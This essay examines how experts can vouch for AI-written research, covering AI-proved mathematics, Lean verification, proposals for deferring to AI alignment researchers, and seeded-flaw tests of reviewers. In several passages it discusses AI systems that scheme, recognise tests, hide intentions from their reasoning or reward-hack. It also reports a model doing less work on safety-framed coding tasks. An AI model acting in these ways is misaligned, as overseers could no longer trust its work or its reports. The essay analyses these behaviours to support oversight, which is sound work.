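The main argument for relying on employees is that they know more than outsiders. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an outsider reading an agent's papers finds the flaws in 60 of 100 flawed results and rejects those 60. An employee with access to the code and training records finds the flaws in 80 but explains away 20 of them. Both accept 40 flawed results, so if they treat sound results equally well, their endorsements are equally reliable. If the employee explains away only 10, the employee's endorsement is more reliable despite the bias. An outsider with an employee's access would avoid this trade-off between knowledge and bias, but a team of six cannot examine everything that a large company's staff know.

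Employees also provide strong evidence when they speak against their own interests. The researcher who checks bad news twice provides weak evidence by approving a result but very strong evidence by rejecting one. They reject only 1% of sound results and 36% of flawed ones, so a rejection lowers the chance that a result is sound from 50% to 3%. A rejection after a single check would lower it only to 14%. Anthropic's admission about training pressure is credible because it goes against the company's interests. So is OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra does less on coding tasks with a safety framing, which casts doubt on research that the company would like to use.

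It isn't always obvious whether a statement is against a company's interests. A warning that a model is dangerously capable may worry regulators but impress investors, so it is weaker evidence than an admission that a safety test was faulty, which does little to promote the company. The five employees who initially thought Opus 4.6 could replace a junior researcher are a similar case. Their answers could have made the release harder to justify, which is a reason to take them seriously, but the employees may also have been proud of the model.

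An insider's word is most useful on specific facts that few others can know and that someone could later check, such as whether training penalised certain kinds of reasoning. Even then, the first answer may be wrong, as METR discovered. An insider's overall judgement of safety is less useful, because interests can influence many small decisions without producing an obvious mistake. A skilled outsider with similar access is usually better placed to make that judgement.

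All of this assumes that employees can speak freely. In October 2026, OpenAI fired three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were really fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, and that OpenAI disputes this. Balesni also wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak.

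If he is right about that, readers should be less reassured when OpenAI's staff raise no objections. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that there is a 20% chance of a serious problem with a model. If staff who knew of one would speak up 80% of the time, their silence lowers that chance to 5%. If they would speak up only 20% of the time, the chance falls only to 17%.

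## What has mathematics learned from AI proofs that few people understand?

Mathematicians can sometimes establish that a result is correct without relying on anyone's honesty or independence. They write the proof in a language that a computer can check, and anyone who doubts the result can rerun the check. They developed this practice partly because human reviewers had tried and failed to finish checking another human's proof.

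In 1998, Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which is that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than the pyramid in which grocers stack oranges. The proof filled about 250 pages and depended on roughly three gigabytes of computer code and data. The *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, gave it to twelve referees. After about four years, they reported that they were 99% certain the proof was correct, but could not vouch for all the computer calculations and had no energy left to continue. The journal published the paper in 2005.

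"99% certain" is more informative than a bare approval, but the referees had no track record with similar proofs to show whether the figure was accurate. 99% certainty is also a lower standard than it sounds, because mathematicians build theorems on other theorems. If a hundred independent results each have a 99% chance of being right, the chance that all are right is only 37%.

Hales spent another eleven years removing the doubt. He and a large team rewrote the argument for proof assistants, which are programs that check every step of a proof, and finished in 2014. They found and fixed mistakes in the original. Nobody now has to rely on the referees' opinion of the calculations. A reader still has to check that the formal statement is really about packing spheres, but this means reading a few definitions instead of 250 pages and the code.

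### A proof that mathematicians believed but could not follow

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* presented a solution to one of the seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and the proof shows that the equations can break down, with a fluid's speed becoming infinite at some point. OpenAI published a 166-page paper written by AI and a formal proof in Lean, a proof assistant. About 10,000 AI agents worked on the problem for 88 hours. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*, formalising and verifying the proof took another 17 hours.

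Mathematicians quickly came to believe the result, mainly because the Lean code compiled, meaning it passed the computer's check. But NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) quotes several who had learned very little from it. James Maynard of Oxford found it very difficult to get any human understanding from the proof. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University, who uses AI in his own research, complained that the paper does not explain which parts are important and which are routine, though he thought it could advance the field if it were seriously rewritten.

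There was also a dispute over credit. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, who had been working on the problem with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, alleged that OpenAI had learned of their approach and used it. OpenAI denied this. Lean cannot settle this kind of dispute, because a proof's validity doesn't depend on who had the idea.

On 11 September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published a statement criticising the "misaligned goals" of AI companies and mathematicians. Martin Hairer, one of the signatories, wrote that nearly 8,000 mathematicians had endorsed it by 22 September.

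### What the advisory group recommended

OpenAI responded by approaching several mathematicians about an external advisory board, but they preferred to set up an independent group, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI). Its nine members include the Fields medallists Hairer, Timothy Gowers and Edward Witten. The members are unpaid and have no power over any company's decisions. Hairer (2026) wrote in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI* that it would be very naive to expect AI companies not to spin the group's advice for publicity.

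AGMAI asked mathematicians for their views, received more than 600 replies and published *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* on 29 September 2026. In it, the group first asks companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that other scientists cannot use. For companies that continue, it gives separate rules for papers that somebody understands and papers that nobody does.

A mathematician who fully understands a paper and takes responsibility for it should post it, submit it to a journal and give talks about it, as is customary. Talks test understanding better than a signature does, since it is hard to answer colleagues' questions about an argument you have not followed.

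If nobody understands the paper, AGMAI expects the company to do much more. It should search the literature for earlier uses of the same ideas and have a model rewrite the proof in a readable style. It should also formalise the proof as far as possible and, if finishing would take too long, state how much it has formalised. It should disclose the model's name, the prompts, the time taken, the estimated cost and a summary of the model's reasoning. The company should then help fund work to understand the result, with existing nonprofit institutions deciding who gets the money.

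AGMAI also wants companies that release many results at once to disclose how they chose the problems and how many comparable ones the model failed to solve. Readers who see only the proofs don't know the number of failures, which affects what share of the proofs is likely to be wrong. Suppose a model attempts 4,000 problems, solves 300, and writes a convincing but false proof for 3% of the rest. That makes 111 false proofs, or 27% of the proofs it offers. If it had attempted only 400 problems and solved the same 300, it would have written three false proofs, or 1% of the total.

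### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts covering 372 groups of related results, and it withdrew three the next day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised fourteen others, repairing proofs and correcting claims, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, was not surprised that an error had spread between papers, and thought OpenAI should have announced the formally verified ones first.

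About 42% of the main results had a formal proof in Lean by late November, according to repository figures in Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports a company representative's estimate that OpenAI had published about 50% without full verification. The two figures may not count the same thing, but by either, about half of the collection still depends on people reading it.

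That reading is slow. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist and Lean expert at Imperial College London, looked at thirty manuscripts in his area, thought seven were relevant, and found only one that was formally verified. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the 722 to be correct or fixable but some to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He worries most about the results without a Lean proof. In December, *Millennium Prize Problems Status Update* (Cole, 2026) reported on HumanLean, which flags mismatches in AI proofs, and on a test of nine papers that found no errors. Nine papers are too few to be very reassuring, because even if 28% of a large collection were flawed, a perfect test of nine picked at random would find no errors about one time in twenty.

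OpenAI consulted AGMAI about the release but only partly followed its recommendations, judging by International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* and Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*.

| AGMAI's recommendation | OpenAI's release |
| --- | --- |
| Name the model | Not done |
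| Publish the prompts | Not done |
| Summarise the model's reasoning for each result | Done for 10 of the 372 groups |
| Give the time taken and the cost of computation | Estimates of computing use, averaging about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking per result |
| Formalise each proof, or state how much of it is formalised | Formal proofs for about 42% of main results, and a warning that some of the others may contain errors |
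| Use a repository that no AI company controls | OpenAI's own GitHub repository, which keeps earlier versions |
| Say how many comparable problems the model failed to solve | Statistics on the roughly 4,000 problems attempted |

Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the unsolved problems too. It is unclear who chose the problems. Some mathematicians doubted that anyone at OpenAI would have thought of such specialised questions and suggested the model had posed them itself.

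AGMAI advised OpenAI on how to release the manuscripts, but it did not endorse the results. The press mostly got this right. Free Press Journal wrote that OpenAI had consulted the group on how to release the work and that nobody had independently verified the claims. International Business Times noted that the group had not endorsed the findings, but it also attributed to AGMAI a statement that the release included solutions to "hundreds" of open questions, which sounds like an endorsement. NPR had earlier called AGMAI "OpenAI's independent panel", although the group's members had turned down the idea of a company board. A casual reader could easily assume that three Fields medallists had checked the proofs.

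### What Lean checks and what people must still judge

To use Lean, someone writes definitions, the statement of a theorem and a proof in Lean's formal language. A fairly small program called the kernel then checks that every step follows from the axioms and from results already proved. If the proof passes, the formal statement is true given the axioms, unless the kernel has a bug. This holds whether a person or an AI wrote the proof, and whether or not anyone has understood it.

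A formal statement can be true without being the statement people wanted to prove. In Lean, for example, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives zero, so 3 − 5 = 0. Suppose a programmer wants to prove that a bank's customers can never go into debt, and defines a customer's balance as deposits minus withdrawals in natural numbers. Lean will accept a proof that the balance never falls below zero, but that proof would be valid even if every customer had withdrawn far more than they deposited.

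A formal proof may also differ from the paper published with it. In September, Howlett wrote in *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* that Lean certification "all but guarantees" the correctness of the Navier–Stokes proof. In October, a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge showed that the Lean proof does not match the one in the paper. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen still thinks the Lean code accurately reflects a solution, and that OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. The theorem is probably correct, but mathematicians who struggled through the 166-page paper because they thought Lean had verified it were reading an argument that Lean had not checked.

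The clearest example of what is left for an endorser to do is OpenAI's proof about Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces. On 26 October, OpenAI announced that a model had proved that the theory exists, meaning it has a rigorous mathematical construction, which is half of another Millennium Prize Problem. OpenAI withheld the 1,147-page proof from the public and gave it to five physicists, who declared themselves satisfied on 10 November. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that they had checked whether the Lean code corresponded to the problem. They wrote that they "do not claim to fully understand" the proof itself.

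When Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) vouched for OpenAI's proof, they concentrated on the part that a computer could not check for them. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, they explain that a computer settles whether the formal proof is valid, and that the hard question is whether the theorem proved is the one announced. The formal statement OpenAI gave them was at first slightly too weak to show that the theory constructed was Yang–Mills theory, so they wrote stronger tests, which the submission passed. Lean would have accepted a proof of the weaker statement, so this correction depended entirely on the physicists' expertise.

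Even so, experts disagree about what the theorem establishes. Peter Woit, a mathematical physicist at Columbia, argues in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that it proves only a weak kind of existence. The official description of the prize problem explicitly says that weak existence is not enough without proof of certain properties of the theory, which Woit thinks OpenAI has not provided. Arthur Jaffe, who wrote that description with Witten, is one of the five physicists, and Witten has called the proof a "very important milestone". Their views deserve weight, but a milestone need not meet the terms of the prize, and Woit bases his objection on the description they wrote. They can all accept the Lean code as correct and still disagree about this.

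Critics also objected that the physicists kept the material secret while they checked it, since nobody else could challenge OpenAI's announcement in the meantime. AGMAI called for immediate release. On 25 November, the physicists published everything they still held, marked each item as unassessed, and wrote that the release was "not an endorsement". Douglas and colleagues still think a short, fixed delay is useful, because it lets experts publish a result with an explanation of what it does and does not establish. That seems reasonable if the company also waits to announce the result.

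### How the Riemann proof reduced the need for trust

On 20 November, Alpöge announced that he had used Anthropic's model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. He published a four-page note and 17 million lines of Lean. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified both the statement and the proof. Mathlib, a shared library of formal mathematics, already contained a definition of the Riemann hypothesis, and the checkers confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement, not an easier rewording of it.

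They also guarded against errors in the checking. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports that dozens of people recompiled the code, and that Sutherland confirmed the main theorems used only Lean's three standard axioms and no other unproved assumptions. Several independent proof checkers accepted the proof. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the communities ran these checkers on an inert copy, in case the original files contained malicious code.

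Alpöge had an obvious conflict of interest because he works for Anthropic, which made Claude and was about to sell shares to the public. This is a good reason to be careful with his account of how much Claude contributed, but it hardly affects the case for the theorem, because people with no stake in the company could run the same checks. Alessandro Maria Masullo had also written a rival proof without AI. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that he had shared his work with other mathematicians months earlier, and that they were still working through the 900-page draft. Reviewers had certified 17 million lines in a day, but Masullo's draft took longer to check because people had to read it.

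Certification did not bring understanding. Alpöge wrote that he was presenting the argument before mastering much of the mathematics around it, and he hopes to simplify and explain it. The Clay Mathematics Institute still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November. Under its rules, it will consider a prize only if a solution appeared in a qualifying publication at least two years earlier and mathematicians generally accept it.

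### Why alignment research is harder to certify

A famous mathematician's opinion that each step of a proof is valid adds almost nothing for a reader who can run the checks or who trusts the many people who have. Most claims in alignment research have no such check, so an endorser's word matters more.

In the invented deception test, a computer could confirm the recorded count of lies, and might prove that the scoring program does what its designers specified. But it could not prove that the test situations resemble real use, because nobody has formally defined that resemblance. Researchers also have no agreed formal definition of an AI system that is not scheming, whereas the Riemann hypothesis had an agreed definition before Alpöge began. If they wrote one, somebody would still have to judge whether it captured everything they were worried about. The Yang–Mills physicists found OpenAI's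 formal statement too weak, even though their field has far more precise concepts.

A lack of understanding is also more dangerous in alignment research than in mathematics. A theorem stays true even if nobody understands it, so mathematicians can take their time to learn from it. But a training method that makes today's model honest may fail on a more capable one, and developers who do not know why it worked will find it hard to tell when it is about to fail.

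AGMAI's recommendations apply to alignment research better than Lean does. A company could state for each AI-written alignment paper whether any person fully understands it, and which parts a person or a computer has checked. It could also report failed attempts, which may matter even more in alignment than in mathematics. A proof that Lean has verified is valid no matter how many false ones the model wrote first. But if an alignment method is the best of many attempts on a benchmark, its score may be partly luck, and readers can allow for that only if they know how many attempts there were.

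## Can an expert vouch for the AI system instead of its results?

Checking one alignment result can take an expert days, and an AI agent may produce many more in that time. The expert may therefore prefer to vouch for the agent instead of each result. Readers of a press release may not notice the difference between an expert saying they checked a result and saying they have reason to trust the system that produced it.

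An expert's statement about the system can change how likely we should think a result is to be sound before anyone has looked at it, but it applies equally to every result, so it can't help anyone tell the sound ones from the flawed ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an expert tests an agent and correctly finds that 90% of its results are sound. If a colleague then checks each result and approves 90% of the sound ones and 40% of the flawed ones, an approved result has a 95% chance of being sound. If half of the agent's results were sound instead, an approved result would have a 69% chance.

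Trusting the agent therefore makes a check of the result more useful. But an expert who is wrong about the agent does more damage than one who wrongly approves a single paper, because the mistake misleads readers about everything the agent writes.

### Judging the work and judging its source

Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, calls judging the results output-focused evaluation and judging how they were produced process-focused evaluation. He gives the example of a string theory textbook, which a reader can evaluate by trying to understand its claims, or by asking about the reputations of the professors involved and how the book was reviewed.

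Most real judgements combine assessing the work with assessing whoever produced it. Carlsmith imagines a detective who believes Bob's alibi partly because it is detailed and consistent, and partly because Bob seems unlikely to be able to invent such a good story. If Bob were superintelligent, the same story would be much weaker evidence. The same applies to a detailed, consistent paper by a persuasive AI.

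Carlsmith also describes a manager whose code review catches innocent mistakes but would miss bugs that an employee had deliberately hidden. The review is still adequate if the manager has good reason to think the employee isn't hiding anything. People often have this kind of evidence about human colleagues but may find it harder to get about an AI, so they may have to check the AI's work more strictly than a colleague's.

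Carlsmith takes evaluating the process to mean understanding how an AI will generalise from work people can check well to work they can't. Researchers can study its behaviour, or use interpretability tools to look for its aims inside the network. If those tools were good enough, they could provide strong evidence that an AI was trying its hardest even on a task nobody could grade. But a scheming AI could distort the evidence, and Carlsmith argues that researchers would then have to rely more on checking the output. He is more hopeful about such checks for experiments than for conceptual research, which people mostly evaluate by thinking and arguing about it. So if experts cannot rule out scheming, they have no good way to vouch for an AI's conceptual research.

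A commenter on *Can we safely automate alignment research?* objects that ordinary science also depends heavily on conceptual progress. That seems right, and it means a strong record in experimental work may already reflect some conceptual skill. It also means people may be able to check an experiment without being able to check an idea it depends on.

### Why scientists trust their colleagues

Scientists have long relied on work they could not check. *Epistemic Dependence* (Hardwig, 1985) describes a particle physics paper with 99 authors. About 50 physicists collected the data, and five groups in different places examined more than two million pictures to find 47 events of the kind they wanted. Many of the authors would not have known how a given number in the paper was obtained. All 99 were experimentalists, so none could have revised the theory if their result required it, and most theorists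 could not have run the experiment.

In such cases, Hardwig says, B has good reasons to believe that A has good reasons to believe a claim. B need not have A's reasons or even be able to understand them. Hardwig argues that a person who refused to depend on anyone would end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs. Even scientists repeat an experiment only if it is important and something about it seems suspicious.

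Hardwig denies that B's reasons are evidence for the claim itself, because the case for the claim is no stronger after B learns about A. This is a narrower sense of "evidence" than the one used in Bayes' rule. He adds that a chain of people relying on each other has to end with somebody who has the evidence. If no human understands an AI-written argument, the chain ends with the AI, and everyone else is relying on the AI to have had good reasons.

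Hardwig says a layperson may reject an expert's view on the grounds that the expert is biased, lying, covering for colleagues or giving in to pressure. He observes that these accusations matter less between equals, who can test each other's arguments. An alignment researcher who cannot evaluate an agent's work is in the layperson's position, and so needs to know about the agent's motives.

In a second paper (1991), Hardwig argued that trusting someone's word involves trusting their moral and epistemic character (roughly, their honesty and their competence as an inquirer). *Believing on Trust* (Kappel 2014) develops this idea by describing what the people in a social system must be like for beliefs based on trust to count as knowledge. Trust in science thus depends on more than one colleague's good character, and it is unclear how much of this social system an AI agent can replace.

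### What could take the place of character?

When people can't check a colleague's work, they rely on several of the colleague's traits. Researchers can look for something in an AI that serves the same purpose, even if the AI has no character in the human sense.

| Trait in a human colleague | Closest evidence about an AI agent | Why it may fail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Competence | Its error rate on tasks that people can check | Other tasks may be harder in ways the record doesn't show |
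| Honesty | Tests for scheming, its written reasoning, signals from inside the network | The agent may recognise a test, or leave bad intentions out of its reasoning |
| Care when nobody is looking | Surprise checks on work that seemed uncheckable | The agent may be able to tell which work people can grade |
| Awareness of its own limits | Whether it admits failure, and how often it is right when it is confident | People need the right answers to compare with |

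An agent could pass every test for scheming and still exaggerate its results. Bowkis and colleagues explicitly allow for isolated misbehaviour, such as reward hacking, in an agent that is not scheming.

Colleagues also help keep a human scientist honest, because they can question the scientist's judgement and hold the scientist responsible. The philosopher Inkeri Koskinen argues that trust in science depends on this accountability, so people can rely on an AI but cannot properly trust it. Even if this is partly a dispute about words, the difference in accountability is real, because an AI agent has no career to lose. A company may also replace the agent within months, and the old version's track record won't necessarily apply to the new one.

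In some ways, though, an AI is easier to investigate than a person. Researchers can do things with it that a human colleague wouldn't agree to, such as putting it in the same situation a thousand times, changing one detail to see what happens, and inspecting its reasoning.

Another option, which Carlsmith considers, is to train an AI on so much of a trusted researcher's work that people could expect it to act like that researcher even where they couldn't check its output. He calls it a very open question whether this would work, especially since the training data would not include the researcher's thoughts.

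### Should people defer to AI researchers?

Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, sets demanding conditions for deferring to AIs in *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* By deferring, he means letting AIs do virtually all the work of building their successors, managing outside risks and making strategic decisions. The AIs must not be scheming, must pursue people's interests on messy, confusing work that is very hard to check, and must be wise enough to form accurate beliefs with little or no feedback.

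Greenblatt hopes for a "Basin of Good Deference", in which AIs that start out good enough, though imperfect, make each later generation more aligned, wise and competent. He would defer only to AIs slightly above the minimum capability needed, because more capable ones are harder to oversee and more likely to scheme. People could also defer on some tasks before others. He tentatively puts the AIs' chance of managing the risks at over 90% if they start well, even with only about a month's lead over other sources of danger.

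That figure is conditional on a good start, which is what an endorser would have to certify. Greenblatt mostly assumes that somebody else has ruled out scheming and made sure that behavioural tests aren't badly misleading. He also acknowledges that deferring in a hurry would be very risky. His conditions are a useful list of what vouching for a system would require, but an expert who has tested only its coding and statistics has barely begun to check them.

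Joshua Clymer, in *Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to do* (2025), asks only for agents that are "not egregiously misaligned", meaning that they mostly do their work in earnest, as people do, and are no more sycophantic than the people they would replace. Developers would train them on research questions and grade how they reason, for instance whether they update on evidence and identify important uncertainties. To avoid rewarding agreement, graders would use questions they had no strong opinions about, such as how student loan policies affect university enrolment. Clymer argues that if the agents stayed earnest as the work became harder, people would be no worse off than if humans had done it.

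Clymer was responding to a worry he attributes to Eliezer Yudkowsky and John Wentworth, that AI trained by people who don't know how to solve a problem will return their own bad ideas as "slop". A commenter on his post defines slop more exactly as work that is "very subtly bad in a way that is difficult to distinguish from quality work", and finds that correcting a language model's mathematics can take longer than doing it from scratch. Clymer replies that agents trained to look for subtle mistakes will find them insofar as humans can identify them. His reply doesn't address the mistakes that humans can't identify, which are the ones that make a task hard to supervise.

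The same commenter argues that an agent may be neither earnest nor conniving, because its aims could be unstable or depend on its surroundings. Clymer answers that people are like this too, and that human institutions often correct themselves over time. The commenter thinks AI could go wrong in stranger ways than people do, and that nobody has experience with such failures.

Even if Clymer is right about each agent's motives, his comparison with humans seems too favourable to the agents, because copies of one agent are more likely than different people to share a mistake. An earnest agent might also not be good enough at conceptual research, and could convince both itself and its reviewers of a wrong conclusion.

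Another proposal drops verified alignment as the goal. Its premise is that an AI that evaluates other AIs has to decide what counts as misalignment before it can test for it, and that nobody has an independent standard for checking that decision. Officials face a similar problem when a rule doesn't quite fit a case and they have to use discretion. On this view, people could delegate the decision to an AI that handles such cases well and predictably, and that lets people find and correct its mistakes. This is more realistic than demanding complete transparency, but people would still have to verify that the AI meets these conditions. An AI that behaves differently when it detects a test could appear to meet all of them.

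### What a perfect record shows

Suppose an expert gives an agent 100 tasks, checks every answer and finds no errors. The largest error rate that is reasonably compatible with this record is the p for which

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰ = 0.05

This gives p ≈ 0.03. An agent with an error rate above 3% would have less than a 5% chance of completing all 100 tasks without a mistake, so the expert can say with 95% confidence that the rate on tasks like these is below about 3%. For longer error-free records, the limit is roughly three divided by the number of tasks, so lowering it to 0.1% would take about 3,000 tasks without a mistake.

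The calculation assumes that the tasks are independent and that the expert catches every error. If the 100 tasks were really ten tasks, each in ten nearly identical versions, the limit would be about 26%. If the tasks were independent but the expert had an even chance of missing each error, the limit would be about 6%.

An agent's record on tasks the expert can check isn't enough to vouch for its work on tasks the expert can't check, because an agent that makes mistakes only on uncheckable work will have the same perfect record as one that never makes mistakes. The expert also needs an argument that the agent performs similarly on both.

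Some invented numbers show how much depends on that argument. Suppose the expert thinks there is an 80% chance that the agent is as reliable on uncheckable work as on checkable work, and a 20% chance that it is wrong half the time on uncheckable work. The chance that an uncheckable result is wrong is then up to

0.8 × 3% + 0.2 × 50% = 12.4%

If the agent completed 10,000 checkable tasks without an error, the risk would fall only to about 10%. Almost all of the remaining risk comes from the possibility that checkable tasks differ from research that experts can't fully check, and more tests on checkable tasks don't reduce it.

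There are already signs that an AI system's performance can differ between kinds of tasks. The agents that wrote the two rejected NeurIPS-style papers were good at engineering but reasoned badly about what their experiments showed. GPT-6 Astra put less effort into coding tasks with a safety framing, so performance may differ even between two sets of coding tasks.

### What would connect the two kinds of work?

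Testing how the agent's performance changes as checking becomes harder could support the argument. Carlsmith suggests training an AI on physics problems of one difficulty and testing it on slightly harder ones that people can still grade, to learn how it might do on problems they can't. Suppose, with invented figures, that an agent is wrong on 1% of tasks that take an hour to check, 3% of those that take a day and 9% of those that take a week. It would then be rash to assume a low error rate on work that nobody can check. If the rate stayed at 1%, the expert would have a much better case, although the agent could still fail on tasks that are harder to check than those tested.

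An expert can also test the agent on tasks that have known answers but seem uncheckable to the agent. Clymer suggests training an agent without alignment research from 2020 to 2025 and seeing how much of it the agent can rediscover. Kirgis and colleagues did something similar with unpublished papers. But a critic of Clymer's proposal argues that, for the test to work, the agent must be unable to tell original research from work that people know how to evaluate. The critic adds that withholding enough knowledge to ensure this might make the agent a poor research assistant.

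If developers rewarded the agent for correct answers on checkable tasks and for human approval on the rest, it had different incentives in the two cases, and its success on the checkable tasks is weak evidence about the others. Interpretability could help if it showed that the agent reasons the same way and has the same aims in both. An expert could also record the agent's forecasts now and score them later, since a claim that nobody can check today may be checkable in a year, though a developer in a hurry may not wait.

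Some gaps will remain, because developers need an AI to refuse opportunities to cause a catastrophe but can't safely give it a real one to see what it does. Carlsmith's later essay *Giving AIs safe motivations* describes this basic problem as "generalization without room for mistakes".

### What the expert can honestly say

An expert who has tested the system but not the result can report what the tests found, which version of the agent was tested, and what kinds of task the tests covered. If the new result is of the same kind, the expert can also say how likely it is to be wrong. If it isn't, the expert can explain why the test findings might still apply and how much confidence that argument deserves. The expert can't truthfully claim to have reviewed the result, and calling it sound would claim more than the tests support.

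For the deception test in the invented endorsement chain, an expert might say, "This version of the agent made no errors in 100 analyses like this one, so I expect it calculated the 2% correctly, though I haven't checked. I have no comparable evidence about whether it can design a test that predicts how a model behaves after release." A board would learn that the arithmetic is probably right and that somebody still has to examine the test.

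## How can an endorser's reliability be measured?

A board that receives an expert's endorsement has to decide how far to trust the expert. That depends on how often the expert approves sound work and how often they approve flawed work, and readers of real endorsements seldom know these rates.

Testers can estimate these rates by giving the endorser work whose quality they already know or will find out later.

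| Method | How the testers know the right answer | Whose mistakes the endorser has to catch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Seeded flaws | They put the flaws in | Usually the testers' |
| Finished research | Another team has already answered the question | The AI agent's own |
| Tasks that specialists can grade | Specialists judge the work | The AI agent's own |
| Forecasts | Someone repeats the experiment later | Whatever mistakes the work contains |

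### Seeded flaws

A seeded flaw is an error that testers deliberately put into a piece of work to see whether a reviewer finds it. In 1998, William Baxt and colleagues sent 262 reviewers for a medical journal a manuscript with 10 major and 13 minor errors, and the reviewers missed two-thirds of the major ones. That year, Fiona Godlee and colleagues reported that reviewers found an average of two out of eight weaknesses in a modified paper. In *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (2008), Schroter, Black and colleagues tested 607 BMJ reviewers on three papers with nine major errors each. The reviewers found an average of 2.58, 2.71 and 3.0 of these errors, or roughly 30%, and short training courses made little difference.

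These figures are shares of errors, but a reader needs to know what share of flawed papers an endorser approves. Baxt's reviewers missed most of the errors, yet only about 7% recommended acceptance, because someone who notices three serious errors out of ten has enough reason to object. If a reviewer has an independent one-in-three chance of finding each error, the chance of missing all ten is under 2%. If the paper has only one error, the chance of missing it is 67%. An AI-written alignment paper may well have only one serious flaw, such as the telltale file name in the invented deception test, so a test with ten flaws per paper would make endorsers look much more reliable than they are.

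Suppose, with invented numbers, that testers slip 20 papers with one serious flaw each into an endorser's ordinary work. The endorser finds 12 of the flaws and approves the other eight papers, for a detection rate of 60% and a false-endorsement rate of 40%. Because the sample is small, the 95% Wilson interval for the detection rate runs from about 39% to 78%, so the false-endorsement rate could plausibly be between 22% and 61%. If the endorser approves 90% of sound results, an approval could raise the probability that a result is sound from 50% to somewhere between 59% and 80%, depending on the true false-endorsement rate.

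If the endorser found 120 flaws in 200 papers, the interval would narrow to between 53% and 67%. But at half a day per paper, that test would take 100 working days. Testers could instead pool the results of many endorsers, which would give a good estimate of the average endorser's reliability but not of any particular endorser's.

### What newer tests have found

Most recent tests with seeded flaws examine AI reviewers, but they are relevant to human endorsers because some of them ask an AI for help. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in 30 preprints on astrophysics and machine learning. The best system in astrophysics, which was the team's own, found 71% of the errors in that field, and the best system in machine learning found 81%. Two small models trained specifically for reviewing found less than 3%. The detection rates of three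 leading models with identical instructions differed by about 50 percentage points, so an endorser's measured rate may no longer apply after they switch AI assistants.

In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026), the best of several AI systems found 71 of 100 errors in psychology papers, and the systems together found 93. The seven errors they all missed were omissions. For example, Litvak deleted one paper's statement that the researchers had reported all their measures, and no system flagged the omission. Human endorsers may also find missing sentences harder to notice than wrong ones, but the test included no people.

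Litvak did not measure false alarms, and the systems that found more errors generally made more comments too. An endorser who rejected everything would have a perfect detection rate, so testers also need to include sound work. Zubeldia and colleagues included unaltered copies of their papers, and most systems had false-positive rates below 10%. But an unaltered paper isn't necessarily sound. For *To Err Is Human* (2025), researchers checked 316 possible mistakes that an AI checker flagged in 60 papers about AI, and confirmed 263. An endorser who rejects a supposedly sound paper may be right, so testers should read the reasons before counting the rejection as an error.

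*Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026) tests judgements closer to those that alignment research needs. It takes experiment plans from papers at leading machine-learning conferences and changes about 2% of the text to introduce a flaw, such as a comparison that alters two things at once. Claude Opus 5 saw each of 1,858 pairs in both orders and picked the sounder plan both times for 78% of them, where guessing would succeed for 25%. An endorser normally sees a paper without a sounder version to compare it with. When Opus 5 scored each plan separately, it gave the sounder one the higher score only 69% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The models sometimes preferred a flawed plan because it was more detailed or followed common practice.

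Ebadian and colleagues also had people with graduate training in machine learning check a sample of the flaws, and estimate from this that 86% of the items are valid. In most of the disputed cases, the checkers agreed that the edit changed the experiment but not that it made the experiment clearly worse. This seriously limits seeding, because testers can plant a flaw only if they are sure it is one. They can be sure that an average is miscalculated, but often can't be sure whether a set of test situations resembles real use.

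Test results can also depend on what participants are told. Models did better on a set of difficult pairs once they were told that one plan contained a flaw. People may search harder too when they know there is something to find, so testers should mix seeded papers with ordinary ones and not reveal which are which. They must also withdraw the seeded papers before anyone builds on them.

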